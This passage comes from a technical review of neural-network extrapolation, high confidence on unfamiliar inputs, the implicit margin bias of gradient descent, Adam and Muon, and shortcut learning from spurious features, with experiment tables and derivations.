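| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

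The error rate on CIFAR-10 test images was 8.87% for ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET, so the lower confidence on noise did not reduce accuracy. Confidence was also lower on house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training, but not on photographs of other objects. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the highest confidence on any grey-scale CIFAR-10 photograph was 99.60% with ordinary training and 40.41% with ACET, according to the supplement to Hein and colleagues' paper.

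To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

| Training set | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% in valid range, ordinary | Above 95% in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
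| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET usually increased the required factor but never made it infinite, because the theorem still applies to ReLU networks trained this way. It helped greatly on valid images, except in the network trained on house numbers.

### Linear continuation in regression

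We cannot tell from the number of linear regions how soon a ray reaches its last one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained ReLU networks become almost linear immediately outside the training range. The straight lines they fitted to the networks' predictions there always explained more than 99% of the variance.

Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the network's parameters:

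K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

In an infinitely wide network with a suitable random initialization and very small training steps, this kernel does not change during training. The trained network's prediction, averaged over random initializations, then equals that of kernel regression with K. For ReLU units, K(αx, x′) grows roughly in proportion to α for large α, so a weighted sum of such kernels becomes linear along every ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, the difference between the slope and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/α.

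A ReLU network can therefore match a target function far from the data only if the target is nearly linear along rays. In experiments with many network sizes and training settings, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along each ray.

A ReLU network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear function correctly. If all the training inputs are positive, for example, x and |x| fit the data equally well, and the network can represent both. Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer recovers a linear function of d variables everywhere if its training inputs include d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. In the limit of unlimited data, the network also recovers the function if a connected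 part of the training distribution's support reaches every direction from the origin. Least squares without an intercept needs only d linearly independent inputs, because it cannot represent |x|. When Xu and colleagues restricted some variables to one sign in the training data, or held one constant, the networks' extrapolation errors were much larger.

*Exactness at Inference* compares networks with three types of units, trained on y = x² with inputs from −3 to 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues with a slope of about 6, so it predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but the GELU network grew on both sides because it contained units that grow in opposite directions. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while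 the true value is 40,000.

In contrast, a ReLU network extrapolates |x| with almost no error if the training range includes the bend at zero. According to *Exactness at Inference*, extrapolating this well requires that the network can represent the target exactly and that the data determine which of the functions it can represent is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth do not determine the other 47.

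Another way to extrapolate a nonlinear function is to build the nonlinear part into the network. For example, to find the shortest distance from a town to a destination, you can add the length of the road to each neighbouring town to the shortest distance from there, then take the minimum of these sums. If the network is designed to take this minimum, the trained part only has to learn the sum, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks of this kind can predict well on graphs with different sizes and larger edge weights than those in training.

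### Gradient kernels in networks of finite width

In an ordinary network, the tangent kernel changes as training proceeds. A formula by Pedro Domingos still expresses the prediction through the training examples:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ)·ℓ′(f_t(xₙ), yₙ) dt.

Here f_t is the network at training time t, K_t its kernel at that time, and ℓ′ the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. So a training example with a large error changes the prediction at x most when the gradients at the two inputs are similar. Domingos assumed infinitely small training steps on the full data set. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* proves versions of the result for training on random batches, including with Adam, a widely used optimiser. These versions hold on average, up to an error that goes to zero as the step size does.

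The proofs require a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units, but the paper's simplest experiment uses ReLU units. Six units of the form max(0, x − b) are trained to fit y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98. If every threshold b starts at 1, all the units affect the training predictions and receive updates. If one threshold starts at 2, that unit outputs zero at every training input and never changes. But it becomes active beyond x = 2, still with its initial output weight. If this weight is 0.5, the unit adds 1 to the prediction at x = 4. The paper reports a higher test loss when one threshold starts at 2. Similarly, gradient descent for least squares never corrects an initial slope in a direction perpendicular to the training inputs.

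Another experiment in the paper used a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. The gradients for these digits formed separate clusters, but those for the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not. For a network trained on all ten digits, the gradients for the letters M, N, U, V and A had little similarity to those for any digit. The paper concludes that networks mainly memorise and interpolate. The formula alone does not imply this, because least squares also predicts with a weighted sum of training outputs, and its weights can be large or negative outside the convex hull.

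### Drift towards the best constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their networks' outputs moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This at first seems to contradict the high-confidence theorem. The constant was often close to the constant prediction that minimises the training loss. For squared error, that prediction is the mean of the training outputs, and for a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the list of class frequencies in the training data.

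Researchers trained image and text networks on eight data sets with three loss functions, then tested them on changed inputs such as corrupted photographs, sketches and reviews by different writers. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data. Some of the networks predicted both a mean and a variance, and their predicted variance rose with the shift, so the pattern cannot come simply from all outputs shrinking.

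In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the weights of the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions. Features of training inputs lie mostly along these directions, while features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer. If they shrink to zero, only the network's constant terms determine the output. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, these terms alone produced an output close to the best constant.

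This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the two results compare different inputs. Consider a two-class ReLU network without constant terms, where multiplying the input by any positive α multiplies the score by α. Suppose a familiar image has a score of 5 and an unfamiliar image of the same length has a score of 0.5. The confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.62, as Kang and colleagues would expect. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 20 raises its score to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. Kang and colleagues measured realistic shifts, and their theory covers only inputs of length at most 1, while Hein and colleagues let the length grow without limit.

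*Exactness at Inference* also reconciles the two findings, partly by noting that softmax outputs cannot diverge. But that does not explain why the outputs would return to the class frequencies, since the outputs in Hein's theorem are also softmax probabilities, and they approach certainty.

Both effects appear in the experiments of Hein and colleagues. Their ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 99.1% on digits and 46.3% on noise, but scaling random images by 1.5 was typically enough to raise its confidence to 99.9%. The drift can also stop well short of the constant. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still 82.5% confident on noise, while the constant prediction would be 10%, each class's share of the training data. Small deliberate changes to the noise raised this confidence to almost 100% while keeping the pixels in the valid range. Kang and colleagues also found that adversarial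 inputs do not follow the pattern they reported.

Where the drift does occur, a suitable loss can make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues studied a task with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. A network trained to predict rewards therefore drifts towards predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. In tests on four data sets, such networks abstained more often as the shift grew, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward-predicting networks earned increasingly more than the classifiers as the shift grew.

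### Layer normalisation and saturating units

Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides the results by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number does not change the result. If the first layer computes Wx + b and then normalises, its output at αx approaches the normalised version of Wx as α grows, so the prediction along each ray from the origin approaches a constant, which can differ between rays.

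Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps K(x, x) below some constant C for all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. The average prediction of the trained network is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix of the n training inputs and k(x) contains the kernel values between x and those inputs. None of these values exceeds C in size, so

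|average prediction at x| ≤ n·C·max|yᵢ|/λ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The paper prints a bound with a square root over C·max|yᵢ|/λ. That cannot be right in general, because multiplying all training outputs by 100 multiplies the predictions by 100 but that bound by only 10.

If all signals in a finite network pass through layer normalisation, the output is bounded for any fixed weights, because the later layers receive a vector of fixed length. But the bound depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound holds for all weights that minimise the training loss, so the theorem requires its assumptions about training. A bounded score also keeps a classifier's confidence from approaching 1 along a ray, but the limit can still be as high as 0.9999.

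Ziomek and colleagues tested layer normalisation on measurements of 45,730 protein structures. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicted a measure of structural similarity for larger ones. A network with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the same network without it and 27% for boosted trees. On smaller proteins, all the methods explained about 60%. Since tree predictions also become constant outside the data, bounded outputs alone do not account for the advantage. Layer normalisation also improved age estimates for faces from ethnic groups that were missing from the training data.

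Bounded outputs can be wrong. When the training data followed a straight line, the networks with layer normalisation levelled off, while the ordinary network correctly continued the line. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim to have solved extrapolation, and they note that in some applications a model should continue a trend.

Networks of tanh or sigmoid units level off even without normalisation. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that, with one input variable, the output of such a network approaches a constant exponentially fast far from the data. They also state informally that the output levels off near the border of the training range. However, the rate depends on the weights. In the x² example, the sigmoid network's output was about 9 at the border and more than doubled before it levelled off.

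Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast such networks with physical laws, which can describe very different behaviour with one short equation. They classify functions by the differential equations they satisfy, and argue that a model should combine parts from different classes. To test this, they summed the outputs of sigmoid networks of different depths. Beyond the training range, the mean squared error fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh function. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window and from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. The combined network still consists of sigmoid units, so by their theorem it also becomes constant farther out.

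### Feature maps that select a continuation

How far a network can extrapolate accurately depends on what we assume about the target. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for polynomials and deep networks, and shows how the region of stable extrapolation depends on the target's regularity. Such results extend the kind of analysis Demanet and Townsend did for polynomials. They assume a smooth target, but a more specific assumption can allow accurate extrapolation much farther from the data.

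*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares sin x with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on noiseless values of the sine between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One network received x as input, and an otherwise identical one received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% on the training range. The table gives the errors on the test range as a percentage of the sine's mean absolute value, so always predicting zero would score 100%. TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables and TimesFM is one for time series, and the weights of both stayed fixed.

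| Model | Input x | Inputs sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 155.9 | 0.3 |
| TabPFN | 226.2 | 0.1 |
| TimesFM | 8.9 | 1.0 |

The features help because they repeat every 2π, so each test input has the same features as some input in the training range. But if the polynomial were the true function, the same predictions would have an error of about 99.8%. TimesFM also continued with a sine when its data came from the polynomial, so its pretraining had already biased it towards the sine.

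Noise can make it impossible to tell two such functions apart reliably from data in the training range. Let ε be their root-mean-square difference there, n the number of examples, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can identify the true function with a probability above Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) both when it is the first and when it is the second. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 examples and σ = 0.1, the limit is 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. More data raises the limit for this pair, but other pairs agree even more closely in that range.

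They also tested feature maps on real and simulated scientific data. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit within 0.5 astronomical units of their stars (half the distance from Earth to the Sun), then predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass had an error of 3.8% and nearly recovered the exponents of Kepler's third law. A neural network had an error of 79.0% on the original variables and 60.9% on the logarithms. Taking logarithms makes the law linear, but the network still has to extrapolate to the distant planets. In a simulated chemical reaction, linear regression on products of concentrations had no error, while a network had an error of 16.9% with these products and 24.4% without them.

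Classifiers trained on yeast DNA to recognise segments that code for proteins were tested on five other organisms. Features based on the genetic code raised the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, from 0.46 to 0.75 on the tuberculosis bacterium and from 0.61 to 0.96 on a malaria parasite. For tissue images from a new hospital, a correction based on how dyes absorb light raised the area from 0.754 to 0.984. Standardising the colours of each image worked just as well, at 0.987, so the improvement did not require the dye model.

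These results also qualify the claim in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a structure equivalent to the true mechanism. The network with sine and cosine inputs only approximated the remaining relation, yet its error stayed at 0.3% because these features placed the test inputs among the training inputs. But *Exactness at Inference* demonstrates another advantage of knowing the exact form, using a wave pattern called a radial chirp. Given the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test queries. Ensembles of neural networks gave wrong answers to these queries with high confidence, and uncertainty measures based on distance ranked the same queries as the most uncertain.

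Choosing the form is still difficult. Aguilar and colleagues suggest holding out a strip just beyond the edge of the training range and selecting the feature map that predicts it best. In 300 trials with the sine, this method always selected the sine and cosine features, whereas ordinary cross-validation selected them in 81.3% of trials. But the correct features were among the four candidates, and the method cannot detect a change that begins beyond the strip. A nearly correct map can also fail. On an artificial periodic function of several variables, features whose frequency was 10% too low fitted the training range at least as well as the correct ones, but their error outside it was about 30 times as large.

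## Margin maximisation in neural network training and misleading features

If a straight boundary can separate the training classes, the logistic loss has no minimum, because lengthening a separating weight vector always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow throughout training. Under gradient descent, their direction, which determines the decision boundary, converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine, although the loss contains no term for the margin. Researchers call a training algorithm's tendency to reach one solution among equally good fits its implicit bias. This bias influences which features a classifier relies on, and therefore how it behaves when the relation between a feature and the label changes.

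### Why gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

Take a linear score f(x) = w·x and let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) be the signed margin of example i. For large margins the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−mᵢ), so each step of gradient descent adds to w a multiple of

Σ exp(−mᵢ)·yᵢxᵢ.

If two examples have signed margins of 1 and 2, the first has 2.7 times as much influence on the step as the second. If w becomes ten times as long without changing direction, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example has about 22,000 times as much influence. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so w becomes a positive combination of their inputs, each multiplied by its label. The SVM solution is the same kind of combination of its support vectors.

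Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent with a small enough step converges to the maximum-margin direction on any linearly separable data set. Bao (2026) reviews their rates in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. After t steps, the loss is of order 1/t and the length of the weight vector w is of order log t. The angle between w and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

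Training starts in a quite different direction. If w begins at zero, all examples have the same influence, and the first step follows the average of yᵢxᵢ. For classes of equal size, this is the direction from one class mean to the other. In Bao's simulations, w then turned most of the way towards the maximum-margin direction early in training. His theorem is much weaker. If no input is longer than 1 and the geometric margin is γ, it guarantees only that the cosine of the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction soon reaches about γ, or about √γ for favourable data. For γ = 0.1, even the better bound allows an angle of about 72 degrees. Bao leaves the gap between theorem and simulation as an open question.

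### Deep networks and other optimisers

In 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters θ by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms is an example. For these networks the maximum-margin problem is

minimise ½‖θ‖²  subject to  yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

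As Gronich and Vardi (2026) explain in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, any direction in which θ settles satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of this problem. A linear classifier has only one such direction, but a network can have many, and some may give margins far below the largest possible. According to Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, Lyu and Li also observed that in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images, the margin relative to the size of the parameters kept growing after the training error had reached zero.

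The margin of a deep network is the score relative to the length of the parameter vector, whereas the margin of a linear classifier is a distance between inputs and the boundary. A large margin in a deep network therefore does not guarantee that the training inputs are far from the boundary.

Few large networks are trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, divides the recent average gradient of each parameter by the typical size of that gradient, so all parameters move by roughly the same amount. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam favours a large margin in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any parameter. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, favours a large margin in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a network with several layers, the norm used is the largest spectral norm of any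 layer.

The choice of norm can change predictions. Let the training inputs be (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Gradient descent approaches the direction of (0.4, 0.2), the shortest weight vector that gives both inputs a signed margin of 1. Adam approaches the direction of (1/3, 1/3), the vector with the same margins whose largest entry is as small as possible. At the new input (−2, 3), the first vector gives a score of −0.2 and the second gives 0.33, so they predict opposite labels.

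The proofs require a smooth homogeneous network, a suitably decreasing learning rate, and parameters whose direction converges. Ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth, and Gronich and Vardi cover them only under an extra condition that seemed to fail in their experiments. They also leave out the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In an earlier analysis that kept the constant, Adam maximised the Euclidean margin, because it behaves like gradient descent once the gradients become tiny compared with the constant, though real training runs usually stop long before then.

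To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon produced the largest spectral margin. Adam and Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, produced the largest ℓ∞ margins. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU units.

### Spurious features and unfinished training

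A feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same when the setting changes, and spurious otherwise. In photographs of cows and camels, the shape of the animal is stable. The background is spurious if most of the cows in the training set stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A classifier unsurprisingly uses the background if the shape is hard to recognise. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why classifiers use spurious features even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

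The simplest case has two features. The stable feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, so every input is one of the four points (±1, ±1). With weights w₁ and w₂, the examples that follow the correlation have signed margin w₁ + w₂, and the exceptions have w₁ − w₂. If both must be at least 1, then w₁ must be at least 1, and the shortest weight vector is (1, 0). So the maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight even if p is 0.99, as long as the training set contains some exceptions.

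Gradient descent takes a long time to reach this solution. The calculation is short if we use the exponential loss, which closely resembles the logistic loss for large margins, and let the steps become infinitely small. Starting from zero, the two signed margins at time t are

w₁ + w₂ = log(1 + 2pt)  and  w₁ − w₂ = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The spurious weight w₂ is half the difference. It approaches ½·log(p/(1 − p)) and stays there, while w₁ grows without limit. For p = 0.9 the values are:

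| Time t | Stable weight w₁ | Spurious weight w₂ | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The early training steps give the spurious feature a positive weight because it agrees with the label in most examples. Later gradients are too small to remove this weight, and its relative importance falls only because the weight on the stable feature keeps growing. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of the unequal group sizes a statistical skew. They prove the same 1/log t rate for a wider class of tasks in which the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature.

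All four points are on the correct side of the boundary at every time in the table. Errors appear when the spurious feature takes a more extreme value than in training. If that feature is −10 for an example of class +1, the classifier is wrong at time 1,000, when the score is 6.4 − 11.0 = −4.6, but right at time 1,000,000, when the score is 13.3 − 11.0 = 2.3.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates change the gradients but not the maximum-margin solution. Both a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature when the training data included the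 duplicates.

### Why a small group of exceptions is easy to fit

In real data the stable feature also varies from example to example, which can make even the exact maximum-margin classifier rely on the spurious feature. Suppose that in class +1 the stable feature ranges from 0.5 upwards among the many examples with the usual background, but happens to range from 5 upwards among the few with the unusual background. The spurious feature is 1 for the usual background of class +1 and −1 for the unusual one, and class −1 is the mirror image of class +1 in both features.

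A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 2 to give the hardest example a signed margin of 1, so its geometric margin is 0.5. The maximum-margin solution is (0.4, 0.8), with a geometric margin of 1.12. It uses the background to classify the hard majority examples, and the exceptions are easy enough to be classified correctly despite their misleading background. But a new example at (0.5, −1), a hard case with the unusual background, has a score of −0.6 and is misclassified.

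This is typical, because hard examples are rare and a small group is likely to contain few of them. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to random ReLU features of MNIST digits, with the first five digits as one class and the last five as the other. The length of w grew with the number of training examples, as it did on CIFAR-10. They suspect, but do not prove, that it grew because larger samples include harder cases.

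Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on the stable features that gives every training example a signed margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest one that does so for the exceptions alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their lengths a geometric skew. If the spurious feature is ±1 and q = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, they prove that the weight s of the spurious feature in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

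1 − 2√q ≤ s ≤ 1/q − 1.

The upper bound on s follows from two limits on the length of the classifier's stable part. For an exception, the spurious feature lowers the signed margin by s, so the stable part has to supply at least 1 + s, which requires a length of at least (1 + s)‖w_min‖. Its length is also at most ‖w_all‖, because w_all satisfies all the constraints without the spurious feature. Together these limits give 1 + s ≤ 1/q. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole training set, q is 1 and s cannot be positive.

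The lower bound is informative only if q is below 1/4. For q = 0.01, s is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature of a training example that follows the correlation then lowers the example's signed margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify it if its margin was 1. In the small example above, q is 0.1, and the weight of 0.8 lies between the bounds of 0.37 and 9.

Nagarajan and colleagues then added a two-valued feature to the MNIST task and reversed its relation to the label at test time. As the training correlation became stronger, the accuracy of the maximum-margin classifier fell steadily. They also trained ResNets on three sets of altered photographs:

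| Training images | Change at test time | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a line whose colour is correlated with the class | Correlation no longer holds | At least about 10 points |
| Cats and dogs, mostly bluish and a few greenish, regardless of class | All images greenish | At least about 20 points |
| CIFAR-10 with the same line in every image | Line is brighter | At least about 27 points |

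In the last two cases, the added colour or line contains no information about the class. For the cats and dogs, Nagarajan and colleagues identify a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. The brighter line causes errors because it shares a channel with the photograph, so the network cannot treat the two as separate features. But the bounds above apply only to linear classifiers, and the geometric explanation applies to these networks only by analogy. Unfinished training may also have contributed to the errors.

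### A shortcut that is right 90% of the time

A positive weight on a spurious feature does not always cause errors, since the stable feature may outweigh it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, make this objection to Nagarajan and colleagues and look for conditions under which the spurious feature dominates. They call it a shortcut. Each input in their task has the form

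x = (10z, y, δ),

where y is the label, z is equal to y with probability 0.9 and to −y otherwise, and δ consists of 298 independent standard normal variables. The second entry determines the label exactly. In the test data, z equals y with a probability of only 0.1.

A linear classifier was trained with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, its training accuracy was 100% and its training loss about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was about 90% accurate on new examples in which the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate on new exceptions. The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training data and memorised the noise of the roughly 100 training exceptions. It had only 300 parameters, far fewer than the number of training examples, so over-parameterisation did not cause the failure.

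Their first theorem shows that the maximum-margin classifier can behave this way. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of exceptions among them, d the number of features and B the scale of the shortcut, which is 10 above. If n is large enough and

k < n/10,  d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n)  and  B > C₂·√(d/k)

for certain constants C₁ and C₂, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the score than the stable feature does. The signed margin of a new exception is then a normal variable with a negative mean, so the classifier misclassifies more than half of them.

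The proof compares how much different weights add to the length of w. When B is large, the shortcut needs only a small weight, 1/B, to give a signed margin of 1. This weight does not fit the exceptions, so Puli and colleagues give the noise features a weight vector proportional to the sum of yᵢδᵢ over the exceptions. This raises the signed margin of each exception in the sum by an amount proportional to d, because δᵢ·δᵢ is about d. For all other examples, the contributions have random signs and their sum grows only like √d. With enough noise features, the classifier can therefore fit the exceptions and still fit the other examples, with a shorter w than if it relied mainly on the stable feature.

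The theorem does not clearly apply to the experiment, though. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, k·log(3n) is about 800, so 300 features are enough only if C₁ is below 0.38. We can estimate the margins with Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for normally distributed random data. A classifier that uses only the shortcut and the noise has a geometric margin of about 0.1 at best, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. The exact maximum-margin classifier would therefore rely mainly on the stable feature and do well on the test data. With 10 exceptions instead of 100, the shortcut and the noise reach a margin of about 1.8. The shortcut then contributes about five times as much as the stable feature to the maximum-margin score, as the theorem predicts.

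The failure in the experiment therefore probably has another cause. Training may have been far from its final direction, or the optimiser may have favoured a different margin. Small weights on hundreds of noise features do not increase the ℓ∞ norm as long as one weight is larger. In the same kind of estimate for the ℓ∞ margin, the shortcut contributes several times as much as the stable feature, even with 100 exceptions.

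### Adam and gradient descent on spurious features

This estimate suggests that Adam should be more vulnerable to shortcuts than gradient descent, but in experiments with neural networks it was less vulnerable. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained a two-layer network to distinguish the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. The training images had a small patch in the corner, which was red for 0 and green for 1 and 2. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the network trained with Adam classified 86% of them correctly, and the one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) 66.6%.

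In another test, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always agreed with the label, while the digit agreed with it in 95% of cases. The table gives the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of label and digit.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

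Adam did better on all three measures, but both networks failed on most images of the worst group without retraining. The results after retraining show that the hidden layers had learned a good deal about the vehicles that the original last layer hardly used.

Vasudeva and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler model, where one feature allows a straight boundary and a second allows a more accurate, bent one. They prove that gradient descent aligns every hidden unit with the first feature. If each step uses only the signs of the gradient, as in Adam without its averaging, some units also learn the second feature. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights. The linear task of Puli and colleagues has no hidden units to learn additional features, which may be why the comparison gives a different result there.

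### Training for equal margins

If a stable feature determines the label, a classifier that uses only this feature can give every training example the same signed margin. Maximum-margin classifiers require only that every margin be at least 1, so examples that follow the shortcut can have much larger margins than the exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins.

Their second theorem is that in the linear task, with fewer features than examples, a classifier whose signed margins all equal b > 0 must have the weights (0, b, 0, …, 0). These weights do give every training example a signed margin of b. If other weights did too, the difference between the two weight vectors would give a score of zero on every training input. With normally distributed noise and more examples than features, only the zero vector does this, provided that the training set contains both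 exceptions and examples that follow the shortcut.

Least squares finds this solution without any special loss. The squared error on an example is zero only when its signed margin is 1. The weights (0, 1, 0, …, 0) give every example a signed margin of 1, so every least-squares solution must do the same. By the argument above, only these weights do so, and they use only the stable feature. The penalty on signed margins above 1, which made least squares sensitive to distant points, is an advantage here.

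This requires enough data. With more features than examples, many weight vectors give equal margins, and the minimum-norm one uses the shortcut because doing so keeps the norm small. With 2,000 noise features and 1,000 examples, its weight on the stable feature averages about 0.27, and the shortcut contributes about 0.58.

Puli and colleagues use four modified versions of the logistic loss, which they call margin control. Each loss falls until the signed margin reaches a target, then rises. The simplest adds a penalty λf(x)² to the logistic loss. With λ = 0.1, an example's loss is lowest at a signed margin of about 1.2. On the linear task, a margin-control loss raised test accuracy to nearly 100%.

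They also tested the four losses on three standard data sets. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, usually in front of a matching background. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and mentions of certain demographic groups are correlated with toxicity. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model did worst. The first number in each cell is for models tuned with validation data in which these combinations were marked, and the second is for models tuned without this information. For margin control, the ranges cover the four losses.

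| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 70.8; 69.1 | 72.8; 57.5 | 60.1; 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7; 71.7 | 75.2; 53.3 | 69.9; 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0; 60.0 | 81.1; 67.8 | 68.8; 61.4 |
| Margin control | 76–81; 75–79 | 79–83; 70–77 | 68–70; 66–68 |

Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary model to predict which examples contradict the spurious feature, then use these predictions to train a second model. Margin control needs only one model and did better than both whenever the groups were unknown. When the groups were known, its advantage was smaller, and it had none on CivilComments.

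Each figure is the average of only two training runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 9.4 points. Changing the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the CelebA result by more than 20 points. In the best run, the different groups had similar losses. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and weight decay keep margins from growing and so act like margin control. All these networks were over-parameterised, so the second theorem does not explain why margin control helped them.

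Later work supports the underlying mechanism. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study linear classifiers trained with a convex penalty on the score. Label smoothing, a common example, trains a classifier towards probabilities slightly below 1. They find that any such penalty makes the signed margins cluster around a finite target.

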